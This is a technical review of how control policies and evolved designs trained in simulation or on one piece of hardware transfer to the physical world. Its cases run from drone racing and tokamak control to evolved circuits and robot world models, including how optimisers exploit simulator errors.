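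Swift had some physical advantages over human pilots. It reacted in about 40 milliseconds, compared with an average of 220 for experts, and it could sense its own acceleration, which a pilot on the ground cannot feel. But its camera took only a quarter as many pictures per second as theirs. The tighter turn may be faster for any pilot, or only for one who reacts as quickly as Swift. To find out, someone would have to teach the turn to human pilots and time them.

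Swift raced on a track where its designers had collected data, but later competitions have moved towards less familiar conditions. *MonoRace* (2026) describes a system for a contest in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, held alongside a race for human pilots. *SkyDreamer* (2025) lists both that event and Swift's races as occasions when autonomous drones beat human world champions. *On Your Own* (2025), a study of racing in arenas without external tracking equipment, still lists sim-to-real transfer and reliable position estimates at extreme speed as open problems.

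*SkyDreamer* describes a policy that converts simplified camera images directly into motor commands and has flown an inverted loop on a real drone. The paper argues that rewarding a drone for looking at the gates introduces human bias. Swift was rewarded for this because seeing the next gate improved its position estimate. It still looked towards the gates later than human pilots did, so the reward did not simply make it copy them, but it may have kept Swift from finding more unusual manoeuvres.

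### Two plasmas in one vessel

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic fields, in the hope of producing energy from nuclear fusion. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues trained a policy to control TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne. The policy reads 92 measurements and sets the voltages of 19 magnetic coils, 10,000 times a second.

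The simulator calculated the coil currents and the balance of magnetic forces on the plasma. Some properties of the plasma were uncertain, so the researchers varied them during training within ranges based on earlier experiments. They also ended a simulated run if the plasma entered a state that the simulator represented poorly. The policy therefore learned to avoid those states, where it might otherwise have exploited the simulator's errors.

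The resulting policies ran on TCV without further training. They produced several established plasma shapes and a much less common one, in which two separate droplets of plasma stayed in the vessel together for the whole 200-millisecond test. Sustaining the droplets was new for TCV, but the physicists had already chosen that configuration as the target. The search found the sequence of voltages that would reach it.

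A 2023 follow-up on TCV improved the accuracy of the plasma shapes and shortened training for new tasks. In October 2025, Google DeepMind announced a partnership with Commonwealth Fusion Systems to develop control methods for SPARC, a tokamak then under construction.

### Balloons that steer by changing height

Loon, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, used balloons in the stratosphere to provide internet access. The balloons could steer only by rising or sinking to a height where the wind blew in a useful direction. In *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning*, Bellemare, Candido and colleagues (2020) trained a policy to keep a balloon within 50 kilometres of a ground station.

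The researchers trained a policy to control balloons in a simulator that used historical winds reconstructed from weather observations. They added random variations to the winds so that the policy could not rely on one exact record of the weather. They then tested it over the Pacific for 39 days against a controller written by Loon's engineers. The learned policy kept its balloons in range about 79% of the time, compared with 72% for Loon's controller, and used less power to change height.

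Both controllers flew the same kind of balloon, so better hardware or faster reactions can't explain the difference, and Loon's trial is a cleaner comparison of strategies than a match between a person and a machine. The engineers had already come up with the basic idea of steering by changing height, but the policy was better at deciding when to move and how far. Alphabet announced in January 2021 that it was closing Loon, so nobody can repeat the trial with its fleet. Google researchers later released an open simulator based on the project, which others can use to study the problem.

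### Did the real data do the work?

One objection is that these successes depended more on real measurements than on discoveries made in simulation. All four simulators contained real data, and Kaufmann and colleagues say a policy trained purely in simulation performs poorly on a physical drone unless something makes up for the simulator's errors.

The Ace team fitted models of the ball and the joints to measurements, and used human play to decide which shots the policy would practise against. Tables in the Ace paper's *Supplementary Information* (2026) show that 60% of the training shots came from statistical models of human play, including 36% from models of elite players. The other 40% were synthetic. The data shaped the kinds of ball the policy faced and how they flew. The policy learned how to move the arm to return them by trial and error in the simulator, not from the data.

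Researchers can separate the contributions of data and search by giving a different method the same information. Kaufmann and colleagues compared Swift with conventional controllers that plan a path and follow it. With simple physics and perfect knowledge of the drone's position, the controllers matched or beat Swift. With realistic errors they did far worse, and none achieved competitive lap times even when motion capture supplied an accurate position. Swift's learned policy, unlike these controllers, had been trained to cope with such errors.

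In a related test, the Ace team replayed sensor recordings of 139 serves and 484 other shots from the April 2025 matches to differently trained policies and simulated the robot's response. Policies trained without simulated sensor noise or with the wrong delays returned fewer balls on average. Leaving out random disturbances to the bounce made only a small difference. None of these tests removed the match data from the physics models, so they don't show how well Ace would have played without that data.

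The objection is stronger for the serves. A search in simulation generated the candidates, and a smaller real-world search, which relied on coaches, physical trials and match results, determined which ones to keep. About half of the original candidates failed. The final library's success in matches is therefore weak evidence of how good the average simulated serve is.

### Does winning show a new strategy?

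A second objection is that a machine can beat experts by doing familiar things faster or more reliably, which fits much of what Ace does. Its delay from seeing to moving is about 20 milliseconds, compared with about 230 for elite players. In the 2025 matches, the human players' winning shots were faster and had more spin than their other returns. Ace's winning shots were about as fast as its other returns, which suggests that it won mainly by getting the ball back until the other player missed.

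Ace's training also limited the strategies it could have discovered. The rally policy practised single shots, with no simulated opponent to play the next one, so it could not learn that a short ball might set up a smash later. Dürr and colleagues acknowledge that without a model of human behaviour they could not train directly for winning and had to use a substitute objective. The choice between types of shot came from separate rules or from a model trained on human matches, so any new tactic lasting several shots would have had to come from outside the reinforcement learning.

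The robot Ace learned to respond to events that its designers had not planned for in detail. In one rally, the ball clipped the net and changed direction. Within 49 milliseconds, the robot's movement began to differ from the one it would have made for an undisturbed ball, and it returned the shot. This is good evidence of a general skill, but human players also adjust to net balls.

To confirm that a strategy found in simulation is new and works in reality, we need evidence that:

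1. The search produced it, without engineers demonstrating it or rewarding it directly.
2. It works repeatedly on the target system, counting the attempts that fail.
3. It works there for the same reason as in simulation. Recorded movements should match the simulated ones, and removing the key feature should remove the benefit.
4. Independent experts and records of earlier practice contain nothing equivalent.

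The best candidates from the four projects satisfy these conditions to different degrees:

| Candidate | Produced by the search? | Repeated physical success | Same reason as in simulation? | New to experts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ace's early hitting | Yes | Visible across matches | Unclear | No, players already take the ball early |
| Ace's high-spin serves | Partly, as designers rewarded spin and copied human tosses | 54 of 100 unadjusted plans | Probably, for those that worked | More spin than the professionals it faced, but no evidence of a new type of serve |
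| Swift's tighter split-S | Yes | Hundreds of laps | Probably, as the tighter path explains the time gained | Different from three champions' flying |
| TCV's two droplets | The voltages, but not the target | Short experimental runs | Yes, the plasma took the intended form | New for TCV |
| Loon's choice of heights | Yes | 39-day trial | Probably | Better than the engineers' controller, with no distinct new manoeuvre |

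Among strategies that people might have found themselves, Swift's turn comes closest to a discovery. It emerged from a general reward for fast progress, and the measurements show where it gained time. But the comparison covered only three champion pilots, who may know about the line even if they don't fly it. Surveying other pilots or searching race recordings would strengthen the case that the turn was new to people.

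### What the successes share

Most of these systems avoid the physics that simulators handle worst, which is sustained contact, such as maintaining a complicated grip or pushing against a floor, where small errors in contact forces can accumulate. A drone in flight and a balloon touch nothing solid. Magnetic fields hold the plasma away from the walls of the tokamak, and a table tennis ball touches the racket so briefly that the simulator can treat each hit as instantaneous. OpenAI's robot hand is an important exception, because it manipulated objects with its fingers after training under widely varied physics.

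The teams also knew which errors would matter and measured them on the machine they planned to use. Swift's designers recorded their own drone on the race track, and the Ace team measured individual tosses. If the simulator still didn't match the machine, they could correct the simulator, include the variation in training or discard the behaviour. The teams could do this because each project had one well-instrumented target system and a clear measure of success.

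That concentration also limits what we can infer about other machines from these successes. Swift's vision system depended on the track looking the same as it had during data collection, and Kaufmann and colleagues warn that it can fail when the lighting changes. Swift had also never learned to recover from a crash, whereas the human pilots could hit something at full speed and keep racing if the drone still worked.

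## What happens when evolved designs are built, or evolved on real hardware?

The controllers for Ace, Swift and Loon's balloons ran on machines that engineers had designed. Evolutionary search can also design the machine, and the simulator's errors then affect both which bodies it selects and how they move. Some researchers have built a few of these designs to see whether they work. Others have dropped the simulator and scored every candidate on physical hardware.

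### Three printed robots

In *Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms*, Lipson and Pollack (2000) evolved robots made of bars, ball joints, motors that change the length of a bar, and artificial neurons that drive the motors. Each run began with 200 empty designs. Random changes added, removed or altered parts over 300 to 600 generations, and a robot's score was the distance its centre of mass moved during 12 cycles of its neural network. Lipson and Pollack then printed some of the best robots in plastic and snapped in the motors by hand.

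They had restricted what the search could exploit. Their simulator represented only slow movement, in which the robot would stay balanced if it stopped at any moment. It carried no velocities from one step to the next, so the error behind Sims's twitching swimmers could not arise. They also added noise, partly to allow for differences between the simulator and reality.

They built three robots. The physical distances below allow for the printed robots being smaller than the simulated ones.

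| Robot | Simulated distance (cm) | Physical distance (cm) | Physical as a share of simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 38.5 | 38.4 | almost 100% |
| Arrow | 59.6 | 22.5 | 38% |
| Pusher | 85.1 | 23.4 | 27% |

All three robots moved by the same mechanism as in the simulator, but only the tetrahedron went as far as predicted. Lipson and Pollack attribute the shortfall to slipping limbs, which implies that their friction model was unrealistic. The robot with the highest simulated score had the largest shortfall, as we would expect if selection had favoured designs whose performance the friction model overestimated. With only three robots, this could also be a coincidence. Lipson and Pollack do not say how many other winning designs they could have printed, or why they chose these.

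### An antenna in orbit

In 2006, NASA launched three small satellites on a mission called Space Technology 5. Their antennas had to work over a wide range of angles and reflect little power back to the transmitter. Engineers express the reflection as a voltage standing wave ratio (VSWR). If the antenna reflects a fraction $\Gamma$ of the incoming wave's voltage, then

$$\text{VSWR} = \frac{1 + |\Gamma|}{1 - |\Gamma|}$$

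The mission's limit of 1.2 at the transmitting frequency meant the antenna had to reflect less than 1% of the power. The limit of 1.5 at the receiving frequency allowed it to reflect up to 4%.

Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2003), in *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, evolved antennas made of bent wire in an electromagnetic simulator. They used two evolutionary algorithms, one of which allowed the wires to branch. That algorithm scored each design $d$ several times, with small random errors $\delta_k$ in its joint angles and wire thickness, and kept the worst result. Lower scores were better, so the worst was the highest:

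$$F_{\text{worst}}(d) = \max_k F(d + \delta_k)$$

The Ace team averaged each serve over several recorded tosses. A worst-case score is stricter, because one bad variation is enough to give a design a low score. Lohn and colleagues also set the branching algorithm a slightly higher target for signal strength than the mission required, to leave room for errors in the simulation. To save time, they simulated the satellite's surface as an endless metal sheet. They then checked promising designs on a sheet with the size and shape of the real surface.

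The researchers built two antennas, the best from each algorithm, and published chamber measurements for the branching one. Its signal pattern met the requirements. Its VSWR was slightly above the limits, which they attributed to a mismatch in the test equipment and expected to correct. They thought expert designers would probably not have come up with the antenna's irregular, organic-looking shape.

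NASA changed the requirements while these antennas were going through flight tests. According to NASA's *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, the evolutionary algorithms needed only minimal changes to meet the new requirements. Three copies of an evolved antenna flew on the mission from March to June 2006. Lohn, Hornby and Linden (2008), in *Human-competitive evolved antennas*, rate both original antennas as comparable in performance to one a contractor had designed by hand.

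An antenna is an easier case than a walking robot because it has no moving parts, nothing slides against it, and physicists know the equations for electromagnetic fields around metal very well. Most of the uncertainty was in the exact shape of the wire and the effect of the surrounding satellite, and the team allowed for both.

### Robots made of frog cells

In *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms* (2020), Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues evolved bodies from two kinds of simulated block, one passive and one that contracts. They built their chosen design from skin and heart muscle cells of the frog *Xenopus laevis*. The organisms, now known as xenobots, are a little under a millimetre long.

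The first designs did not transfer to living organisms. The team had simulated them on land and let the search fine-tune the timing of each contraction, which produced powerful bounding gaits that spent 47% of the time off the ground. The living organisms, however, sink in water and always keep part of their underside on the dish. The team therefore weakened the simulated gravity, added drag and gave each contracting block a random timing that evolution could not adjust. The new designs touched the ground 93% of the time.

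Several filters then narrowed the choice:

1. The team ran the search 100 times and took the best design from each run.
2. They ranked these designs by how well they kept moving when the timing of their contractions changed at random.
3. They rejected designs that were more than half muscle, and designs with notches narrower than about a tenth of a millimetre, because living tissue closes such gaps.

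They built one of the surviving designs six times, shaping the tissue by hand with forceps and a hot wire. They also suppressed the cells' cilia, tiny beating hairs that could have moved the organisms without help from the muscle.

In 27 ten-minute trials, the organisms moved in the direction the simulation predicted. When the team turned them upside down, they travelled much less far, as their simulated counterparts did when inverted. Turning an organism over keeps its cells and muscle the same but changes which surface faces the dish, so the comparison is good evidence that the shape and the placement of the muscle produced the movement, as in the simulator. It shows little about how often such designs transfer, since all the trials used copies of one design.

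The team also evolved organisms that carried an object in a pouch, but only in simulation. The physical body they built had a similar hole but no muscle. Other predicted behaviors were observed in the dish, such as pairs of organisms colliding, sticking together and circling each other before separating.

The simulation treated the timing of muscle cell contractions as random noise, but the heart cells in the living organisms synchronized with each other, which helped the organisms move.

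The three projects report building only a handful of the many thousands of designs their searches scored. Nobody built a random sample, or a few low-scoring designs for comparison. The results therefore show that evolved designs can work after careful filtering, but not how many would work without it.

### A circuit evolved on a chip

A simulator in which muscle cells fire at random can't reward a body for using the coordination between real cells. In a search on physical hardware, by contrast, anything that affects the hardware can affect the score. Adrian Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, ran such a search on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose cells a computer can rewire by loading a string of bits. He used a 100-cell corner of the chip, described by 1,800 bits.

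The circuit had to tell a tone of 1 kilohertz from one of 10 kilohertz by holding its output at a high voltage for one and a low voltage for the other. Engineers would normally give such a circuit a clock, or a capacitor and resistor, to measure time, but Thompson provided neither. Each cell responded in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of even the 10-kilohertz tone lasted 0.1 milliseconds, more than 20,000 times as long.

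Each of 50 circuits per generation heard five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. If $i_t$ is the output voltage added up over burst $t$, the score was proportional to

$$\left|\,k_1 \sum_{t \in 1\,\text{kHz}} i_t \;-\; k_2 \sum_{t \in 10\,\text{kHz}} i_t\,\right|$$

Thompson had to choose the constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ with care because his measuring equipment responded slightly differently to the two tones. With equal constants, a circuit that merely copied its input to its output got a small positive score, and the search got stuck on such circuits. An error in the measuring equipment can thus reward useless behaviour in a hardware search, as a bug in the simulator can in a simulated one.

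After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit switched cleanly between the two voltages. The experiment took two to three weeks, most of it spent playing tones to circuits. Rewiring a chip takes almost no time, which makes this kind of search practical. Searching for bodies in hardware is slower because each candidate has to be built. In *Evolutionary Developmental Robotics*, Vujovic and colleagues automated this step with a machine that built robot legs of different shapes by additive fabrication, so the legs could be tested physically.

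Thompson tested which cells mattered by fixing the output of one cell after another at a constant value and checking whether the circuit still worked. The circuit needed only 32 cells. Some of these had no chain of connections to the circuit's output, yet fixing them made the circuit perform worse. One cell's output was not connected to anything, and the circuit failed badly without that cell.

Designers treat such a chip as a network of logic gates that pass ones and zeros along wires, so in their model an unconnected cell can have no effect. Thompson suggested that the cells influenced their neighbours through the shared power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. In a simulator built on the designers' model, these cells would have contributed nothing to the circuit's performance, just as springy legs contribute nothing to a hop in a simulator that treats legs as rigid.

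### How far the circuit depended on its chip

The circuit's timing depended entirely on the electrical properties of its parts, which change with temperature. During evolution, the chip's temperature had varied by about 5°C either side of 31°C, and the finished circuit worked perfectly over that range. Thompson then heated the chip to 43°C and cooled it to 23.5°C. At each of these temperatures, the output flickered for one of the two tones.

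Thompson's paper does not report a trial of the circuit on a second chip, although the circuit has a reputation for working on only one. He loaded the final population into a different corner of the same chip. The fittest circuit's score fell by about 7%, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there. After 100 more generations, the population had recovered perfect performance. When he moved this population back to the original corner, the fittest circuit again lost some of its score, but another worked perfectly.

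Small physical differences between two parts of one chip were enough to degrade the circuit. Two chips from different batches probably differ more, so it was reasonable to fear that the circuit would fail on another chip. But its quick recovery suggests that much of the design did not depend on the exact piece of silicon.

### The oscillator that was a radio

Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe another search on physical circuits. Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave, with a frequency of 25 kilohertz and no capacitors. The search could connect ten transistors through a board of programmable switches. Networks of transistors almost never oscillate by chance, so he rewarded a strong output even if it was noise, to give evolution somewhere to start:

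$$\text{score} = a + k\,\frac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\left(f_{\text{target}} - |f_{\text{target}} - f|\right)$$

Here $a$ is the strength of the output, $f$ is its average frequency, and $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings taken over 2 milliseconds. The constant $k$ converts frequency to volts, so that a steady wave at 25 kilohertz scores 3 volts. At 60 hertz or below, only the strength counted.

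Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some of the other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that they produced only a weak signal whose frequency kept changing. They seem to have been amplifying radio waves from computers in the laboratory. Tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial, and an open switch provided the very high resistance that a radio input needs. When someone held a hand near one of these circuits, its output voltage rose.

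The radio worked through real physics, so it exploited the scoring rule rather than a simulator. If the score also measures strength in volts, a 30-millivolt signal scores only 0.03, while holding the right frequency for two milliseconds scores almost 3. A longer measurement would probably have exposed the radios, because their frequency drifted.

Bird and Layzell argue that a new kind of sensor is practically impossible to evolve in simulation, because the programmer must decide in advance which outside influences can reach the circuit. They know of one earlier device that physically built its own sensors. In 1958, Gordon Pask passed current through a dish of iron salt solution, in which metal threads grew and dissolved. He increased the current when the device did well, and after about half a day of this training it could distinguish a 50-hertz tone from a 100-hertz one.

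A search in simulation might evolve a radio, but only if a programmer had first thought to include radio waves in the simulator. In an earlier experiment, Layzell's circuits stopped working when he unplugged the oscilloscope he was observing them with, because it had been their path to ground. A simulated copy worked once it included a resistor in place of the oscilloscope. The simulator could represent the effect, but nobody had reason to include the oscilloscope until the physical circuits failed without it.

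The successful oscillators also depended on their surroundings. Some stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Reloading the design restarted them, whether the iron was on or off, but only if the computer set the switches in the original order. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%. A simulation that included all the stray capacitance the researchers expected in the circuit did not oscillate.

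### Discoveries about one specimen

A discovery made on real hardware may still be a discovery about one specimen. Let $J_i(\pi)$ be the score of a design or policy $\pi$ on specimen $i$, such as one chip out of a production run. We can split it into the average score over all such specimens and a departure from that average:

$$J_i(\pi) = \bar{J}(\pi) + d_i(\pi)$$

The equation has the same form as the one for a simulator's errors, and selection works the same way. A search that scores every candidate on chip 1 favours designs with positive $d_1$, which work better on that chip than on other chips.

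Whether it matters that a design relies on the peculiarities of one chip depends on where the design is meant to run. If Thompson wanted a tone detector in one corner of one chip at about 31°C, his circuit succeeded. If he wanted a design that would work on any chip of the same model, the chip in his laboratory was a stand-in for the others, as a simulator is for a robot. A design that relied on that chip's peculiarities would then fail on the others for much the same reason that a simulator exploit fails on a real robot.

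As a remedy, Thompson proposed scoring each circuit on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages. If the differences between chips are independent, averaging over ten reduces their typical effect on the score to about a third of what it would be with one chip. But ten boards on one bench could all pick up radio waves from the same computers, so a search for general designs would also have to test circuits in different rooms.

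Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Atari*, measured the same problem in learned policies. They built a robot that plays Atari games by moving an ordinary joystick while a camera films the screen. An emulator runs the games, but the policy learns entirely through the physical camera and joystick. Over runs of five and a half hours, the policies improved at all six games the team tried.

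The team then trained policies for six hours and tested each one on the robot and joystick used for training and on another pair of the same design. The policies scored worse on the other pair in all six games, with the largest drops in games that need precise timing. In Pong, the policy moved the paddle towards the ball but kept narrowly missing it. What it had learned about Pong carried over, but its timing seems to have been fitted to the training robot.

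Even small differences in delay could cause this. The system takes about 165 milliseconds to respond to something on the screen, and a policy can learn to act that much earlier. On a robot that takes 180 milliseconds, the same policy would stop the paddle about one frame too late.

A lower score on the second robot could mean that the policy had specialised to the first robot. It could also mean that the second robot or its joystick was worse, in which case a policy trained there would have done no better. Training policies on each robot and testing them on both would distinguish the two explanations.

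In two of the games, the team kept training the policy on the second robot, and its performance improved. The second robot was therefore capable of better play than the policy first achieved on it, which favours specialisation as the explanation. But some of the gain may have come from the extra training, which might also have raised the score on the original robot.

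## What changes when the simulator is itself learned from data?

A search on physical hardware can use effects that nobody thought to simulate. Engineers can also include such effects in a simulator by recording the target system and training a neural network to predict what the system does next. This network, called a learned simulator or world model, replaces the physics engine. Nobody writes down its physics, so its errors depend largely on what the recordings contain.

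### Predictions built on predictions

In *Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) built a learned simulator for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The simulator is a neural network that takes in the last 32 states and motor commands, about two-thirds of a second of movement, and predicts the next state. Each state is 45 numbers describing the body's speed and tilt and each joint's position, speed and torque. To predict further ahead, the software feeds each prediction back in as if it were a measurement, along with the policy's next command. Policy training uses runs of 100 such steps, or two seconds.

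Small errors compound along the way. In the simplest case, each step multiplies the existing error by a factor $a$ and adds a new error $\epsilon$, so the error after $k$ steps is

$$e_k = a\,e_{k-1} + \epsilon = \epsilon\,\frac{a^k - 1}{a - 1}$$

If $a$ is 1.02, the error after 100 steps is about 312 times $\epsilon$, but if $a$ is 0.98, it is about 43 times $\epsilon$. A one-step test measures $\epsilon$ but not $a$.

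Engineers often train such networks by teacher forcing, in which every prediction starts from true recorded states, so the training inputs never contain the network's own errors. Li and colleagues instead had their network predict eight steps in a row from its own output, and trained it to reduce the error over all eight.

Singh, an independent researcher who audited this simulator in November 2026, rebuilt it and compared the two methods on recordings he had kept out of training. Teacher forcing had 10% less error than the other method one step ahead, but twice as much after 100 steps and five times as much after 368. Over two seconds, in which the robot travelled about 1.5 metres, the teacher-forced simulator misplaced it by 0.84 metres and the other by 0.51. Both did worse than assuming that the robot kept its last measured velocity, which gave an error of 0.45 metres.

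Li and colleagues trained policies in their simulator for ANYmal D and the Unitree G1 humanoid, and both policies worked on the physical robots without further training. Early in training, the predicted rewards were higher than the true ones because the policy exploited small prediction errors that favoured it. The gap closed as the team kept updating the simulator's network with new data.

### Fireballs that went out by themselves

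Ha and Schmidhuber had encountered a more extreme version of this problem in *World Models* (2018). They recorded 10,000 rounds of random play in a scenario from the video game Doom, where the player dodges fireballs thrown by monsters across a room. One network compressed each frame into 64 numbers, and another learned to predict the next frame's numbers and whether the player would die. An evolutionary search then tuned a small controller entirely inside the predicted game, scoring it by how many time steps it survived, up to 2,100.

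Some controllers found movements that stopped the predicted monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed, which no movement does in the actual game. The controllers could also read the predicting network's internal memory. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to a player having access to the game engine's hidden state.

The network predicted probabilities for several possible futures, and a setting called the temperature controlled how randomly the simulator picked among them. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and ran each for 100 rounds of the actual game:

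| Temperature | Average score in the learned game | Average score in the actual game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random moves scored 210 in the actual game, so the controllers with near-perfect simulated scores had learned nothing useful. At the lowest temperature, the predicted monsters never fired, whatever the controller did, so it could score well without a clever exploit. At higher temperatures the monsters did fire, and a trick that relied on one exact prediction presumably became unreliable. Too much randomness, however, made the simulated game too hard to learn from.

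Ha and Schmidhuber needed scores from the actual game to find the best temperature. These were easy to get because the game was also a program, but a robotics team would have to run a possibly bad policy on a real machine at each setting.

### A recording without a fall

Singh's audit shows how gaps in a recording can lead to exploits. He used the code, one trained network and one data file that Li and colleagues had released. The file contains 200 seconds of a simulated ANYmal D trotting on flat ground without falling, following about twenty velocity commands.

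Singh trained new copies of the network on this file and then trained a policy inside each of three copies. To test the policies, he built a physics model of the robot by hand in MuJoCo. Li and colleagues' own policy walked well in this model and fell in only 1 of 80 episodes, but the policies trained in the copies fell in all 80. A policy trained in the released network fell in 10% of its test episodes, even though its predicted returns during training were lower than those of all three policies trained in the copies.

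The rebuilt simulators had almost never predicted a fall, with at most 0.2% of 512 simulated episodes ending in one. Even when Singh gave these networks the true movements leading up to a fall, they predicted it within the next 0.2 seconds in no more than 12% of cases. The policies' states and commands were also 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than those of Li and colleagues' policy. A policy could therefore lunge forward and collect reward for speed without falling in the simulator.

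The missing falls can't be the whole explanation, though. The released network also failed to predict all eight falls Singh tested it on, yet some policies trained in it could walk. It had learned from about 750 times as much data as the rebuilt networks. Policies trained in it also lost reward for entering states where its predictions were uncertain, and the three rebuilt simulators had no such penalty.

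Singh then generated 6 million transitions in his physics model, some with heavy noise or random movements, and trained new networks on them. Policies still did not learn to walk. He traced part of this failure to scaling the data incorrectly and training the networks too briefly, so the experiment does not show whether recordings of failures would have helped.

His last experiment trained the released network a little further on data from the physics model. He saved 18 copies at different points and tested each by training two or three policies in it. As mentioned earlier, all 18 predicted better than the original, but 13 gave failing policies. At the original learning rate, 20 small adjustments to the network were enough to cause failure. The copies were more accurate than the original one and eight steps ahead, but only two were more accurate 100 steps ahead. The three copies with the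 lowest one-step error all gave failing policies.

Singh says he does not know why better predictions led to worse policies. One likely reason is that he measured accuracy in the states visited by a policy that already walked well, while a policy in training visits other states. Running Li and colleagues' policy inside each simulator and measuring how well it followed its commands was a more informative test. The resulting ranking of simulators had a correlation of about 0.8 with the quality of the policies trained in them. But the test requires a policy that already works, and it may only measure how far each copy had drifted from the original network.

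Singh's audit covers one robot with one gait and includes no hardware tests. His hand-built physics model differs from the engine that produced the recordings, which may have made the test harder. Training was also short, and even his best policies fell in 31% to 45% of episodes. His main planned comparisons between ways of checking a simulator were inconclusive. The audit is good evidence that one-step accuracy can be misleading, but not of how often this happens with other robots.

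### Disagreement as a warning

If engineers know where a network's predictions are unreliable, they can discourage the policy from going there. In a follow-up that learned only from recorded data, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, gave the network five output layers, or heads, each with its own prediction of the next state. Where data are plentiful, the heads should agree. Where there are none, nothing forces them to. The spread of their predictions, $u$, then reduces the reward:

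$$\tilde{r} = r - \lambda u$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda$ at 0.5 or below, policies earned high predicted rewards, but when tested they collided with things or couldn't walk. A value of 1 worked, but at 2 or above, policies mostly stood still.

Li and colleagues also trained a policy on about an hour of recordings from a physical ANYmal D, again with no falls, and ran it on the robot. They explain that the network only had to be accurate within a narrow range of good walking, and that the penalty kept the policy within that range.

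Singh tested this warning signal on the released network. After 100 steps, the heads' disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the actual error, so it was a good guide to which predictions were worst, but it was far too small to show how wrong they were. Only 4.6% of outcomes lay within one unit of disagreement of the prediction, whereas about 68% would have if the disagreement were a correct standard deviation for normally distributed errors. Reaching 68% would have required multiplying the disagreement by 6.6 after one step and by 31 after 100.

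We can see one reason by splitting each head's prediction into the true state $s$, an error $c$ that all the heads share, and a deviation $d_b$ that belongs to head $b$ alone:

$$\hat{s}_b = s + c + d_b, \qquad \operatorname{Var}_b(\hat{s}_b) = \operatorname{Var}_b(d_b)$$

The five heads share 89% of their parameters and read the same internal memory, so they tend to make the same errors. The spread between their predictions doesn't reflect these shared errors, however large they are. Unfamiliar states probably increase both the shared errors and the errors that differ between heads, which would explain why disagreement still ranks predictions well.

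The released code also averages the five predictions after every step and feeds that average to all the heads as their next input. The spread at step 100 therefore reflects only how much the heads differ after a single step from the same, possibly wrong, state. When Singh let each head continue from its own predictions, the share of outcomes within one standard deviation rose from 4.6% to 33%. Using five separate networks also helped, but their predictions were still far too confident.

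A larger $\lambda$ would correct the spread if it were always too small by the same factor, but no single weight can correct a factor that grows from 6.6 to 31 during a run. The penalty can also discourage the policy from continuing an episode. In the simulator that Singh trained on 6 million transitions, the heads disagreed so much that the penalty outweighed any reward for walking. The policy learned to end each simulated episode at once, and episodes shrank from 228 steps to 1.

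Another precaution is to predict less far ahead. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that an imperfect model will almost unavoidably rank some pair of policies in the wrong order if the set of policies is large enough. Under a looser definition of exploitation, it derives a safe horizon within which a planner can avoid exploiting the model. In *Dream-MPC* (2026), a planner that planned only a short way ahead and replanned at every step showed little sign of exploiting its model on one simulated balancing task, where predicted and actual returns stayed close. However, a planner with a short horizon may miss a strategy whose rewards come later.

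### Training inside generated video

A video world model predicts camera images instead of joint positions. It takes in the current image and the robot's next movements and generates the images that should follow. The policy responds to these images as if they came from a real camera.

Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (*Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, 2026) trained policies entirely inside learned world models and ran them on three real robots. An arm pushed a T-shaped block into position in 9 of 10 trials, a four-legged robot pushed a cube into a goal in 9 of 10, and a humanoid picked up a box by its flexible handle in 8 of 10. A policy that imitated demonstrations picked up the box in 7 of 10, but with so few trials, this one-trial difference could easily be chance.

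At first, the humanoid's policies found exploits. In one, the hand moved into a lifting pose and the box jumped into its grasp. In another, the hand pulled the box closer while staying well away from it. Amigo and colleagues ran these policies on the real robot, recorded what happened and trained the video model on the new data, in effect using each exploit to decide which data to collect next. They repeated this seven times, adding 4.4 hours of recordings to the original 16.5.

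### Testing policies in generated video

Other teams use video models only to compare policies trained elsewhere. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) found in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* that their model preserved the ranking of several policies, although it reproduced the robot's movements much better than their effects on objects.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) tests whether a learned simulator can predict how well robot policies perform. The team adapted Veo, a general video generator, to robot data and compared its predictions with more than 1,600 real trials. In familiar scenes, the simulator ranked eight policies accurately but underestimated their success rates. Each episode lasted only eight seconds, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else.

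*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports an even closer match, with a correlation of 0.983 between predicted and real success rates for six policies over 90 sessions each. But the video model received each policy's sequence of actions in advance, so the policy did not have to react to generated images. This is an easier test than a full simulation, where one wrong image can change every later action.

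In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) let the policies react and found much weaker agreement. They compared seven world models with a physics simulator on 20 two-armed tasks, running each of five policies 50 times per task. Within a task, the correlation between success rates in the world model and in the simulator averaged 0.597 for the best model and between −0.31 and 0.26 for the other six. Repeating the runs in the physics simulator gave a correlation of 0.942, so random variation explains little of the disagreement. Even the best model was almost useless for predicting at which stage of a task different policies would fail.

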